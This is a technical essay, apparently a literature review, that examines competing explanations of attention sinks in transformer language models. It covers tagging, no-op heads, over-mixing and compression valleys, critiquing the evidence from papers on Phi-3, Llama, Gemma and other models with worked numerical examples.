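In the minimal model, the second channel starts out large only at the separator, as massive activations do in language models. After the first layer, it is large at every tagged token. Such a channel is an outlier feature, and in this model the sink creates it by copying its own extreme value to the tokens that attend to it. Zhang and colleagues argued in the first version of their paper that low-rank structure in the attention weights causes both sinks and outlier features. The first layer's value matrix and the second layer's query-key matrix both have rank one in the minimal model, because each responds only to the tag channel.

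This doesn't carry over directly to a real transformer, partly because of pre-normalisation. If the second layer first rescaled every two-channel vector to length $\sqrt2$, no tag could exceed 1.41, however large $s$ was. With $b = 0$ and $d = 1$, tagged tokens would then score at most 2 more than untagged ones, so the query-key weights would have to be larger to compensate. Rescaling would also shrink the last token's 0.8 to about 0.13, because the tag makes up most of that vector's length, while the first token's 0.2, which has no tag beside it, would grow to 1.41. A real model has thousands of channels for content, but a strong tag still takes up part of each tagged token's normalised length.

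### Silencing the sink

The minimal model also shows how tagging differs from a no-op. Setting the separator's value vector to zero in the worked example, with everything else unchanged, leaves the first layer's attention weights the same but reduces the output from 0.598 to about 0.0002.

Most of the failure occurs because the separator's value vector also cancelled the −10 in its own tag channel. Without that cancellation, the second layer attends almost entirely to the separator, whose number is 0. If the second layer can't attend to the separator, the output is 0.533.

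That is better than the 0.475 of a plain average, even though the sink wrote nothing. The numbers before the separator had received an update of 1 from one another, and those after it received almost none, so the two groups still differed. With the separator hidden, a larger $d$ would turn that difference into a nearly correct answer. Tagging therefore requires the sink's value to differ from what the tokens would otherwise have received. In this model every number writes the same update, so a missing update is as easy to detect as a tag. A sink that writes is more practical in a language model, because ordinary updates there vary with the text and a later head could detect a large shared vector much more easily than a missing update.

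### Sufficient or necessary

The theorem shows that tagging can solve the averaging task, by giving weights and proving that they work. The first version of the paper concludes that the mechanism is "not incidental but necessary" for tasks such as averaging part of a sequence. This doesn't follow, because proving that one solution exists doesn't rule out others.

Zhang and colleagues' argument doesn't show that a tag is necessary. A proof of necessity, like Ran-Milo's for the no-op, would start from any two-layer model that averages well and show that it must use a tag.

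If the model has the usual parts of a transformer, other solutions exist, including one that tags tokens without a sink. In the first layer, every token spreads its attention evenly, and only the separator has a nonzero value, say 1 in a spare channel. In the example, the two numbers after the separator receive 0.25 and 0.2, and the two before it receive nothing. A feed-forward block can turn every amount above a small threshold into the same constant. The second layer can then select the tokens that have this constant, except the separator, which is easy to exclude because of its embedding. The threshold limits how long the sequence can be, but no token gets an unusual share of the attention.

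Another solution has no tags either. With even attention in the first layer, each token can store the average of everything so far, counting the separator as 0. That average is 0.233 at the separator, which is the third token, and 0.38 at the fifth and last. In the second layer, the last token attends to the separator and fetches its average and position. A final feed-forward block can then approximate

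$$\frac{5\times 0.38 - 3\times 0.233}{5-3} \approx 0.6 .$$

Here one token in one layer attends heavily to the separator, which isn't enough to make the separator a sink, and no group of tokens ever gets a shared tag.

Both alternatives rely on feed-forward blocks, and the second also needs positional information, so neither disproves that the stripped-down model needs sinks. But language models have feed-forward blocks and positional information, so a claim that they need sinks for such tasks would have to cover models with both.

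The September 2025 revision makes a weaker and more defensible claim. Its abstract introduces a minimal problem that "can be solved through" the mechanism, "and where it emerges through training", but no longer claims that the mechanism is necessary. *Attention Sinks* appeared at NeurIPS 2025 with the same wording.

That claim is arguably more relevant to language models than a necessity theorem for two channels would have been. Training often produces one of several possible solutions, as it did when Ran-Milo's multi-head models formed sinks that weren't strictly necessary. If models trained on the averaging task regularly learn to tag when they could have learned something else, that is a reason to expect tagging elsewhere. The abstract doesn't specify how often tagging emerged or what alternatives the model had. A language model's embeddings also don't include a separator with a ready-made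 extreme value, so the model would have to build that value itself, as the step-up blocks do for the first token and for some full stops.

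## Evidence for tagging in trained models

In the averaging task, tagging works because the second layer has weights that respond to the tag. Showing that a language model works the same way requires finding a sink that catches a group of tokens, a shared vector that it writes into them, and a later layer that behaves differently because of that vector. Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, the February version of their paper, looked for all three in Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters. They found fairly good evidence that a sink catches tokens and writes a shared vector into them, but much weaker evidence that later layers use that vector.

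### Two sinks in one head

On one prompt, the attention weights of head 6 in layer 3 showed two tokens acting as sinks, each catching the attention of later tokens. One channel of the attention output was extreme both at a sink token and at the tokens it had caught. This is expected if the sink has a large value vector, and it distinguishes this head from the no-op heads, whose sinks contribute almost nothing.

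Zhang and colleagues then checked whether the outputs fall into groups using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They projected each token's output onto the top two or three directions and converted the results into red, green and blue values. Tokens that attended to the first sink came out red, and those that attended to the second came out green.

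Some grouping at this stage is nearly automatic. Suppose that half the tokens give a share $\alpha$ of their attention to a sink with value $v_A$, and the other half give the same share to a sink with value $v_B$. The rest of their attention goes to ordinary tokens, whose blended values have variance $\sigma^2$. The variance of the outputs then has two parts:

$$\text{between groups} = \tfrac14\,\alpha^2\,\lVert v_A - v_B\rVert^2, \qquad \text{within groups} = (1-\alpha)^2\,\sigma^2 .$$

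With $\sigma = 3$ and some invented values for the rest, the shares are as follows.

| Attention to the sink | Distance between the sinks' values | Between groups | Within groups | Share between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.09 | 2% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.0009 | 73% |

Even if both sinks in the last row have tiny value vectors and the head is nearly a no-op, a plot would still show two distinct colours, because Zhang and colleagues rescaled the projections to fill the whole colour range. The extreme channel is therefore better evidence of a tag than the colours.

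To test for release, Zhang and colleagues recorded the inputs to the feed-forward block in layer 17 and repeated the procedure. The tokens formed similar groups. Those that had attended to the first sink appeared in green, and those that had attended to the second appeared in brown and yellow. (The change of colours doesn't matter, since PCA doesn't assign a fixed colour to each group.) They take the similarity as evidence that the model has used the tags from the earlier layer.

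The groups in layer 17 may have another origin, though. The tokens that the second sink catches all come after it, so the two groups are probably also two consecutive stretches of text. Tokens from the same stretch have similar positions and often share a topic, and either could make their representations alike. Heads in layers 4 to 16 may also have attended to the same two sinks and written their own vectors. The plot can't rule out these explanations, because Zhang and colleagues computed new PCA directions at layer 17 and did not test whether the direction from layer 3 was still there.

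Even if a tag persists from layer 3 to layer 17, the model may not use it, because vectors stay in the residual stream by default.

The paper includes similar plots for several other prompts, some of which ask for step-by-step reasoning. In one plot, the groups are still visible at layer 38. In two cases, the phrase "Let's think step by step" became a sink in later layers. This is a loose use of the term "sink", because the phrase is an instruction and tokens may well attend to it for its meaning.

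The plots are illustrations, each from a single prompt in the same model. Ran-Milo and colleagues suggest that sinks may form differently in other architectures.

### Pruning away the sinks

Zhang and colleagues also tried to break the mechanism. They did this through pruning, which compresses a model by setting many of its weights to zero. Two of them had developed a pruning method called OATS in 2024, which approximates each weight matrix by

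$$W \approx S + UV^{\top},$$

where $S$ consists mostly of zeros and $UV^\top$ has low rank, meaning that it responds to only a limited number of directions. Two other methods, Wanda and SparseGPT, have no such low-rank term.

A query-key matrix of rank one can be enough to make many tokens attend to one sink, which is a good reason to expect sinks to depend on the low-rank term.

Zhang and colleagues compressed Phi-3 Medium by 50% with each method. In head 6 of layer 2, which may be the same head as before counted from zero, the original model and the OATS version had clear sinks. The OATS version lost its sinks when the researchers set the low-rank terms of that layer's query, key and value matrices to zero. In head 16 of layer 36, the Wanda and SparseGPT versions lacked a sink that the original and the OATS version had. These comparisons come from heat maps of individual heads, so we don't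 know how many sinks each method loses across the whole model.

The low-rank term also does much more than produce sinks. In these experiments, a quarter of the weights OATS kept were in that term. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, this allows a rank of 256, whereas a sink may need only one or two directions. Zeroing the term could remove many other attention patterns along with the sink.

The result also does not favour tagging over the other accounts. The spike gives a sink nearly the same normalised vector in every text, so the query and key matrices need only map that one vector to a high score. Low-rank matrices can do this whether the sink writes a tag, provides a no-op or limits mixing.

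Finally, Zhang and colleagues tested few-shot learning on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects. They put zero to five solved examples before each question. They reasoned that if a model uses tags to tell the examples apart, it should benefit less from the examples when its later sinks are removed.

The three pruned models performed about equally well without examples. The advantage of the OATS version grew with the number of examples, and the SparseGPT version didn't improve. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Wanda and SparseGPT break the tagging mechanism and that this hurts few-shot learning.

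Much of that chain is inference. The paper doesn't repeat the clustering analysis in the pruned models, so it has no direct evidence that tagging broke. It also doesn't show that the sink missing from layer 36 tagged anything in the original model. Phi-3 Medium has only 40 layers, so very few would be left to read a tag written that late.

Each pruning method also changed most of the rest of the model, compressing every linear layer except the embeddings and the output head. Few-shot learning depends on heads that find relevant patterns earlier in the prompt, and those heads may also rely on low-rank structure. If so, OATS could preserve few-shot learning by preserving those heads, with the surviving sinks as a side effect.

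Adding examples also lengthens the prompt. The over-mixing account therefore predicts the same widening gap, if losing sinks increases mixing and mixing does more damage in longer texts. The tagging account arguably predicts it less clearly, because the simplest form of the mechanism can't distinguish between segments that follow identical separators, and few-shot examples usually share a format.

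A better test would remove only the direction that produces each later sink from the OATS model, or restore only that direction in the Wanda model. If either change accounted for most of the difference in few-shot learning, the sinks would be a much more likely cause. Replacing the few-shot examples with unrelated text of the same length would show how much of the effect comes from length alone.

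### What the tags encode

In the September 2025 revision, Zhang and colleagues make the broader claim that tags carry meaningful information, such as whether a statement is true. They base this on probing, which usually means training a small classifier on a model's internal vectors. If a classifier can distinguish true from false statements using only the tags, the tags must differ systematically between the two.

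This goes well beyond the averaging model, where the tag indicates only which side of the separator a number is on. It is plausible for a full stop, which comes after the statement and can collect information from it. But it is harder to reconcile with massive activations, since a spike would make a sink's value vectors, and hence its tags, nearly constant across texts.

A faint trace of the statement could survive even the strong damping that a full-size spike causes. A classifier can detect this trace because training can make its weights as large as necessary, but an attention head would need similarly large weights to use the same information. High accuracy would therefore be more convincing for sinks with weak spikes. Comparing the tags with the tokens' own representations would also help, since a tag adds little if the truth of the statement is just as easy to read from those representations.

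Another result links sinks to truth, but it doesn't require tags to encode anything. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* describes SinkProbe, a hallucination detector that uses scores for how much attention the sinks receive while a model generates text. The paper interprets heavy attention to sinks as a sign that the model is relying less on the input and more on what it learned in training. If so, the detector could work equally well even if every sink wrote the same vector in every text.

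In the revision, Zhang and colleagues also report that in reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, the mechanism spans more heads and explains more of the variance in the tokens' representations. That makes the tags more prominent, though not necessarily more useful. Reasoning models also tend to write long texts with a lot of punctuation, which provides many candidate sinks. Running the same text through a reasoning model and the model it was built from would separate the effect of training from that of the text.

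*From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) independently found sinks in three such models, which have 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and are based on Llama and Qwen. The sinks persisted after the models were trained to reason on the outputs of DeepSeek R1. The paper also suggests that the special tokens that open and close the reasoning serve mainly as structural markers, a role similar to tagging. Its interventions, however, changed the activations of key tokens within the reasoning. These changes could flip the final answer, which is evidence that the content of those tokens matters but has little bearing on tagging.

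Finally, the revision reports that sinks are just as common in models with query-key normalisation. These models rescale each query and key to a standard length before comparing them. Leaving aside learned scale factors, if each has length $\sqrt{d_h}$ and $\theta$ is the angle between them, the score is

$$\frac{q\cdot k}{\sqrt{d_h}} = \sqrt{d_h}\,\cos\theta .$$

With 128 dimensions, no score can exceed 11.3, but a sink with that score still gets 98.8% of the attention against 1,000 tokens with a score of zero. Sinks that rely on the direction of their key, as Gu and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B, should therefore survive this kind of normalisation. Their survival would make the tagging account relevant to more models, but it would be consistent with every explanation of what sinks are for.

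### Secondary sinks

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the earlier accounts are right about the first token and that tagging explains the later sinks, which vary from text to text. They argue that a constant bias wouldn't move with the text and that an idle head shouldn't need more than one sink.

A newly identified kind of sink, which forms later in the network, allows a partial check on this division. Researchers already knew that tokens other than BOS can become sinks, but the ones they had found behaved much like BOS, emerging at the same layer, persisting throughout the network and drawing a lot of attention. In *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues call all of these primary sinks. Across 11 model families, they also found secondary sinks, which form in the middle layers, last for a varying number of layers and draw less attention.

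Specific feed-forward blocks in the middle layers create secondary sinks by turning a token's representation into a vector that points in nearly the same direction as that layer's primary sink. The longer this vector is, the more attention the token gets and the more layers the sink lasts for. The primary sink weakens at about the depth where the secondary sinks appear. In larger models, secondary sinks occur more often, and their locations and lifetimes follow more regular patterns.

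Secondary sinks partly fit the tagging account, because they don't have to be at the start of the text and they form early enough for many later layers to read a tag. But their direction is a problem for the account. If a secondary sink has the same normalised vector as the primary sink (the first token), every head gives the two sinks the same value. Tokens that attend to the secondary sink then get the same update as tokens that attend to the primary one, so a later layer can't tell the two groups apart.

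Imperfect alignment would leave some room for a distinct tag. Suppose that a secondary sink's residual vector has a component of length $a$ along the primary sink's direction and a perpendicular component of length $b$ that holds the token's own content. After normalisation, the content is $b/\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$ times as large as it would be without the parallel component.

Suppose a head's primary sink has a score of 8.8 and a value of zero, while 100 ordinary tokens have scores of zero. If the secondary sink's own content doesn't affect its score, that score is $8.8\,a/\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$. The last column of the table is the product of the attention and the remaining content, which gives the strength of the distinct tag as a share of the largest possible one.

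| $a/b$ | Score | Attention to the secondary sink | Own content remaining | Strength of the distinct tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.76 | 49% | 10% | 5% |
| 5 | 8.63 | 45% | 20% | 9% |
| 2 | 7.87 | 28% | 45% | 13% |
| 1 | 6.22 | 7% | 71% | 5% |

The stronger a secondary sink is, the more attention it draws and the less content of its own it has to pass on. In this example, a sink of moderate strength is the best tagger, but even its distinct tag is only about an eighth of the maximum. These figures are invented, but the trade-off should hold wherever the shared direction attracts the attention. Whether real secondary sinks write useful tags depends on how closely they align with the primary sink and how large their value vectors are in the heads that attend to them.

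Secondary sinks also weaken the argument that idle heads have no use for several sinks. If the first token draws less attention in the middle layers, a head that needs a no-op there may benefit from another token with a matching key and a small value. A near copy of the first token's direction provides both. Wong and colleagues found that secondary sinks appear as the primary one weakens, which fits this explanation at least as well as it fits tagging.

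### Changing the tag

The missing evidence is a test that changes the tag and leaves everything else alone. In Phi-3 Medium, let $u_A$ and $u_B$ be the average updates that the two sinks in layer 3 write into the residual stream. For every token that attended to the first sink, one could make the replacement

$$x_i \;\leftarrow\; x_i - u_A + u_B$$

just after that layer. The token would keep its content and position but carry the other group's tag. If later heads retrieve tokens by their tags, they should now treat this token as part of the second group. Adding a random vector of the same length as $u_B - u_A$ to other copies of the token would show how much disruption any change of that size causes.

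In a related intervention, described in the informal write-up *Let That Sink In*, He and Liu (2025) halved the sink token's attention score in every layer, and the sink disappeared. They infer that the sink partly sustains itself, because each layer adds some of the sink's value vector to the other tokens, which helps later layers direct those tokens' attention to the sink. If so, later layers do use something that tokens carry from the sink, but they use it to retrieve the sink itself rather than the group of tokens that attended to it.

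The intervention is hard to interpret because it changes attention directly. Suppose a sink has a score of 8.8 and competes with 1,000 tokens whose scores are zero. Halving the score before the softmax would cut the sink's share of the attention from 87% to 8%, without any contribution from the value vector. He and Liu note that their change halves the sink's updates, which suggests they halved the weights after the softmax instead. In that case, the sink's weight in each layer starts at half of what it would have been. Shrinking only the value vector, without changing the attention weights, would test their explanation properly.

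Such updates aren't always necessary, since many heads in Gu and colleagues' small models formed a sink on an extra key whose value was fixed at zero.

In a robot-control experiment, Zheng and colleagues erased a shared vector without changing the attention weights, and the robot performed better. However, nearly every action token receives that vector, so it can't separate one group of tokens from another, and the result provides little evidence about tags from sinks later in a text.

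A shared vector could also be useful without marking a group. Ruscio et al. (2025) propose in *What Are You Sinking?* that sinks provide reference points for a stable coordinate system in representation space. They find that sinks emerge in the earliest stages of training and that the type of reference frame depends especially on how the model encodes position. On this view, removing the same vector from every token might harm the model even if it left the differences between tokens intact. By contrast, swapping the tags of two groups should matter mainly if the model uses the tags to tell the groups apart.

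## Whether sinks keep tokens apart or draw them together

Barbero and colleagues argue that attention sinks keep tokens from becoming alike. In the February 2025 version of their paper on tagging, Zhang and colleagues suggest nearly the opposite, that sinks may cause rank collapse because tokens that attend to the same sink cluster around it and end up in a low-dimensional space. They don't test this. In October 2025, *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, which Barbero co-wrote, added a proof that massive activations compress a model's representations, but still maintained that sinks limit mixing.

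These claims conflict less than they seem, because "alike" can refer to the distance between tokens, their directions, or the entropy of all the tokens together. A sink can change one without changing the others.

### What a sink adds to two tokens

In this example, two tokens have residual vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). To keep the arithmetic short, we let each token attend to both and set its value vector equal to its residual vector. In the first row of the table, each token splits its attention evenly between the two. In the other rows, each gives 90% to a sink and splits the rest evenly between the two tokens.

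| Attention | Update to token 1 | Update to token 2 | Distance afterwards | Cosine similarity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even, no sink | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) | 1.41 | 0.60 |
| Same sink, value (0, 0) | (0.05, 0.05) | (0.05, 0.05) | 1.41 | 0.10 |
| Same sink, value (2, 2) | (1.85, 1.85) | (1.85, 1.85) | 1.41 | 0.91 |
| Different sinks, values (2, 2) and (−2, −2) | (1.85, 1.85) | (−1.75, −1.75) | 5.28 | −0.99 |

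The two tokens start 1.41 apart, and adding the same vector to both doesn't change that distance. But it can greatly change their directions, which matters because pre-normalisation passes only the direction to the next block. A sink with a value of zero keeps the directions further apart than evenly spread attention does, while a sink with a large value pulls them together. Two sinks with different values push apart the groups of tokens that attend to them.

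So Barbero and colleagues can be right about sinks with small value vectors, and Zhang and colleagues about tokens that share a sink with a large value vector. The robot-control model that Zheng and colleagues studied seems to have the second kind of sink, since its action tokens spread out when the sink's value vector was set to zero.

However, the suggestion does not explain rank collapse in general. Zhang and colleagues cite Noci and colleagues' work on collapse, which assumes that every token spreads its attention evenly. In that model, the tokens align without any sink.

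### Compression valleys

A compression valley is a stretch of middle layers in which the token representations, taken together, have low entropy. Let the rows of $X$ be the residual vectors of all the tokens at some layer. The singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ measure how much of the rows' length lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions, chosen so that the first direction captures as much as possible. With $\lVert X\rVert_F^2$ for the total squared length of the rows, the matrix entropy is

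$$H(X) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\lVert X\rVert_F^2} .$$

It is zero if every row lies along a single line and highest if the squared length is spread evenly over all available directions.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues prove in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* that one very long row forces the entropy down. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector $x_1$, and $R$ the total squared length of all the others. If $\theta_i$ is the angle between $x_i$ and $x_1$, their alignment with the first token is

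$$a = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i>1}\lVert x_i\rVert^2\cos^2\theta_i ,$$

which lies between 0 and 1. The theorem is that $\sigma_1^2 \ge M + aR$.

The proof is short. The value of $\sigma_1^2$ is the largest total squared length that the rows can have along any one direction. Along the direction of $x_1$, the first row contributes $M$ and the others contribute $aR$, so the maximum can't be smaller than their sum. Dividing by $M+R$ and writing $c = M/R$ gives

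$$p_1 \ge p = \frac{c+a}{c+1}, \qquad H(X) \le -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)+(1-p)\log(r-1),$$

where $r$ is the rank of $X$. The entropy bound assumes that $p$ is at least $1/r$, which is no restriction when the spike is large. Its last term covers the worst case, in which whatever lies outside the top direction is spread evenly over the other $r-1$.

If a text has 1,000 ordinary tokens and the first token's vector is 1,000 times as long as each of theirs, then $c = 1000$, and the entropy is at most 0.021 bits out of a possible 10 or so, even with no alignment. With 100,000 ordinary tokens and the same spike, $c$ is only 10, and in a model with 4,096 channels the bound rises to about 1.5 bits. The valley can therefore get shallower as a text grows, even if the spike stays the same.

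### One long row

The theorem doesn't require the other tokens to resemble one another. This matrix has four tokens, and only the length $K$ of the first one varies:

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} K&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

| $K$ | Entropy of all four rows | Entropy of the last three | Distance of all four from their mean | Distance of the last three from their mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
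| 1 | 2.00 bits | 1.58 bits | 1.73 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 0.24 bits | 1.58 bits | 8.79 | 1.41 |
| 100 | 0.004 bits | 1.58 bits | 86.6 | 1.41 |

The last three tokens stay perpendicular throughout, but the entropy of the whole matrix falls almost to zero. The entropy would also be zero if all four rows were identical, so a low value could mean either a spike or a collapse.

The long row lowers the entropy, which makes the tokens look compressed, but it also increases the distance from the mean, which defines rank collapse. By that second measure the tokens look spread out, although three of the four haven't moved. Pre-normalisation rescales each row to the same length, which brings the entropy back to 2 bits whatever the value of $K$, so the next block receives no sign of this kind of compression.

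Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues find that $aR$ stays small compared with $M$ in the compressed layers, so the spike accounts for nearly all of the top singular value. This identifies the cause of the valley but doesn't show that the other tokens are distinct. Since $a$ can't exceed 1, $aR$ must be small compared with $M$ whenever the spike is large, even if all the other tokens point the same way. Testing whether they are distinct would require the entropy of the other rows alone, as in the third column of the table.

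### Measurements and ablations

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tracked the entropy, the sink rate and the length of the BOS vector through the layers of six models, including Pythia 410M, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. They used the 7,500 training problems of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and cut off prompts at 1,024 tokens. In most of the models, the BOS vector grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in the first few layers. At about the same depth, the entropy dropped and the sink rate rose towards 1. Within each model, this depth was the same for every input, and in Pythia 410M it was layer 5.

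Changes in BOS length and changes in entropy from one layer to the next had an average correlation of −0.9. This result adds little because the theorem makes a strong correlation of this kind almost inevitable. BOS length and the sink rate one layer later had a weaker correlation of 0.58, which is more informative because no theorem guarantees it.

The pattern held on code, web text and harder mathematics. It also appeared in Llama 3 70B, Qwen2 72B and gpt-oss 120B, though the evidence for these three comes from a single prompt. In the Pythia models, the spike, the valley and the sinks all emerged around step 1,000 of 143,000 training steps.

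To test causation, the researchers deleted what the feed-forward block adds to the BOS vector at the layer where the spike forms. In Llama 3 8B, where this is the first layer, the BOS vector then stayed at most twice as long as other tokens' vectors, the sink rate fell from 0.85 or more to zero at every depth, and the entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, the spike forms in stages, and only deleting all the stages removed the compression completely. In some models the compression disappeared but the sinks remained, so the two are not quite the "two sides of the same coin" that the paper's full title describes.

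The ablation in Llama 3 8B is also an unplanned test of the over-mixing account. It left the 32-layer model with no first-token sinks and no spike to distort the entropy. The entropy should still have gone to zero if the tokens had then collapsed, but it did not.

How much this counts against the account depends on the units. The paper gives the entropies in bits but labels its plots as normalised entropy. The label makes it more likely that 0.5 is a fraction of the maximum, which would mean the tokens still occupied many directions. But if the value is 0.5 bits, about 89% of their squared length could lie along a single direction, which would be much closer to a collapse. Even if 0.5 is a fraction, the tokens may have become more alike than they were with the sink. Checking this would require comparing the entropy of the non-BOS rows before and after the ablation.

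### Mixing, compressing and refining

From these measurements, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that language models process text in three phases, which they call Mix-Compress-Refine.

| Phase | Approximate depth | BOS vector | Typical attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix | 0–20% | No spike yet | Spread over many tokens |
| Compress | 20–85% | Far longer than the others | Mostly on the sink |
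| Refine | 85–100% | Less than 10 times as long as the others | On the token itself or the one before |

In the first phase, tokens gather context from one another. The spike then forms, sinks shut off most of the mixing, and the model processes each token largely separately. Towards the end, the vectors of ordinary tokens grow until BOS no longer dominates, and heads make small, targeted updates. The boundaries between phases are loose, since some models mix broadly only in their first layer, and the vectors of ordinary tokens already start to grow at 40% to 60% of the depth.

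Gemma 7B follows the same sequence in a different way. Its token vectors are very long from the start, probably because of the embedding layer, and the model shortens all of them except the BOS vector.

The researchers also compared how strong the sinks were across 20,000 educational web pages. The pages with the strongest and weakest sinks differed mainly in the middle and late layers, while the amount of mixing in the early layers was almost the same. This fits the finding that heads can be dormant on one kind of text and active on another.

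The last phase is harder for the over-mixing account to explain, because heads there limit mixing without a sink, by attending to one nearby token. This is consistent with sinks limiting mixing in the middle of the network, but it shows that the same models also use another method. Bloom 1.7B, the only one of the six models without rotary position encodings, returns to broad mixing at the end, presumably because it can't produce such sharp positional patterns.

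Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use the phases to explain why different tasks favour different layers. On 32 embedding tasks, such as grouping texts by topic, representations from 25% to 75% of the depth beat those from early and late layers by 10% to 20%. Next-token prediction kept improving up to the final layer, and the larger models barely improved on multiple-choice questions until about halfway through the layers. They believe compression helps embedding tasks by discarding irrelevant detail.

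The timing matches, but the valley may have little to do with performance on these tasks. The low entropy comes from one row, the BOS vector, which is nearly the same for every text. A classifier that reads the vectors of other tokens gains nothing from the BOS vector's large norm. The middle layers may well hold representations that suit such tasks, but the entropy of the whole matrix is poor evidence that compression is the reason.

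### Gemma 7B with and without BOS

A measurement by Barbero and colleagues bears more directly on whether sinks keep tokens apart. They gave Gemma 7B addition problems of growing length, with and without BOS, and calculated $\mu(X)$, the distance of the token representations from their mean. The distance was smaller without BOS, as the over-mixing account predicts.

As defined, $\mu(X)$ sums over every token, BOS included, and the small matrix shows what one long row can do to it. The effect of that row is easy to separate out. If $X_{\text{rest}}$ contains the other $n-1$ tokens and $\bar{x}_{\text{rest}}$ is their mean, then

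$$\mu(X)^2 = \mu(X_{\text{rest}})^2 + \frac{n-1}{n}\,\lVert x_1 - \bar{x}_{\text{rest}}\rVert^2 .$$

The last term comes from BOS. It should be large in the middle layers of Gemma 7B, because BOS keeps its length there while the other tokens shrink. Removing BOS removes this term, so the total can fall even if the other tokens stay where they were or move slightly apart.

We can check this by looking at how the gap changes with length. Suppose every ordinary token is at distance 1 from the mean of the ordinary tokens, BOS is at distance 100 from that mean, and removing BOS doesn't affect the other tokens.

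| Ordinary tokens | $\mu$ with BOS | $\mu$ without BOS | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.0 | 10.0 | 90.0 |
| 1,000 | 104.8 | 31.6 | 73.2 |
| 10,000 | 141.4 | 100.0 | 41.4 |

A gap that comes only from the BOS row shrinks as the text gets longer, so a widening gap would be much harder to explain by that row alone. It would suggest that the other tokens draw together without the sink.

The BOS row would distort the total far less near the end of the network, where Gemma's token lengths even out again. Leaving the first row out of both calculations would remove this distortion at any depth, but taking BOS away may still damage the model in ways unrelated to mixing.

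### Silent sinks and sinks that write

The two accounts also seem to differ on what a sink contributes, because a sink must write almost nothing to act as a no-op but must write something to act as a tag.

The same update can meet both requirements, because a no-op has to be small compared with the residual stream, while a tag has to stand out from the rest of the head's output. Suppose a sink gets 90% of a head's attention and has a value vector of length 0.2, a fifth of the usual length. The remaining 10% is split evenly among 100 tokens whose value vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The sink then contributes a vector of length 0.18 to the update, and the other tokens together contribute one of length only 0.01. This update changes a residual vector of length 20 by less than 1%, yet nearly all of it is shared by the tokens that attend to the sink this way. If 30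 heads wrote in the same direction, the shared part would reach a length of 5.4, which a later layer could easily detect.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the first token provides a no-op while later sinks provide tags. This division would avoid the conflict. The abstract of their September 2025 revision still distinguishes the first token, which is a sink in every prompt, from punctuation, which is a sink only in some. However, it attributes catching, tagging and releasing to attention sinks in general.

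The first half of the division has reasonable support. The first token's value vectors are short in the Llama 3 models, and *Attention Needs to Focus* reports that the entries of the sink token's value vector also vary much less than those of other tokens. The main support for the second half is the tagging head in Phi-3 Medium, which has two sinks, so at least one must come after the first token.

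Other later sinks seem to contribute as little to attention's output as the first token does. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, Wong and colleagues found sinks at the 1st and 11th tokens of a text, and both had much smaller value vectors than ordinary tokens. In a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, they tracked secondary sinks at positions 1120, 2768 and 9530. These tokens had ordinary keys and values up to layer 22, after which both shrank to about the size of those at BOS.

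When secondary sinks form, tokens whose vectors were perpendicular become nearly the same. This is a small case of tokens drawing together, but it affects only the sinks, not the tokens that attend to them.

These results don't rule out tagging by later sinks, partly because of how Wong and colleagues searched. They first identified sinks by their attention and found that these pointed in nearly the same direction as BOS. In a wider survey of 11 model families, they then counted only tokens with a cosine similarity to BOS above 0.95, which would have excluded a sink with a distinctive vector to write. They also found secondary sinks only in Qwen models and models built on them, and none in Phi-4, the closest relative of Phi-3 Medium in the survey.

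The first token may do more than switch heads off. If that were all it did, a built-in way to switch heads off should replace it, as it did in the small models that Gu and colleagues trained with an extra key. But Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still found spikes and sinks at BOS in gpt-oss, where every head has a learned sink term. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a test of the same kind of term in another model. The term absorbed most of the spare attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others, and the developers left the term out of their final design.

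Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that the learned term falls short because it has no value vector, so the model still needs BOS to add a constant bias. A simpler possibility is that the first token gives a head finer control over when to be idle and when to be active, even if that token adds nothing to the head's output. The first token's score depends on the query of the token attending to it, whereas the term in gpt-oss is one fixed number per head. The extra key in Gu and colleagues' models also responded to the query, which may be why it could completely replace the first token as the sink.

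Some researchers treat sinks as places where a model stores information. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) contrasts a null position with a staging area, where the model stores information and retrieves it later. In models that process both images and text, the sink encodes global information that shapes the output, according to work cited in *BOS Summary* (2026).

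With an ordinary causal mask, the first token can't play this role for the text or image that follows it, because it attends only to itself. Its output can differ from head to head but can't depend on later tokens. A later sink, such as a full stop or an image patch, can pass on information about the tokens before it, though a strong spike would remove most of that ability. This difference is a firmer basis for the proposed division than the size of the value vectors.

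## Models trained without sinks or without outliers

Several groups have trained language models without attention sinks, and most of these models perform about as well as ordinary ones or slightly better. If language models needed sinks, we would expect them to perform worse without any. The implications for the purpose of sinks depend on what else each design provides the model.

Sun and colleagues made the broadest comparison, in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. They trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing one part of the design at a time. By their account each model got 100 billion tokens. (The batch size and number of steps they list multiply to only 10 billion, so one of these figures must be wrong.)

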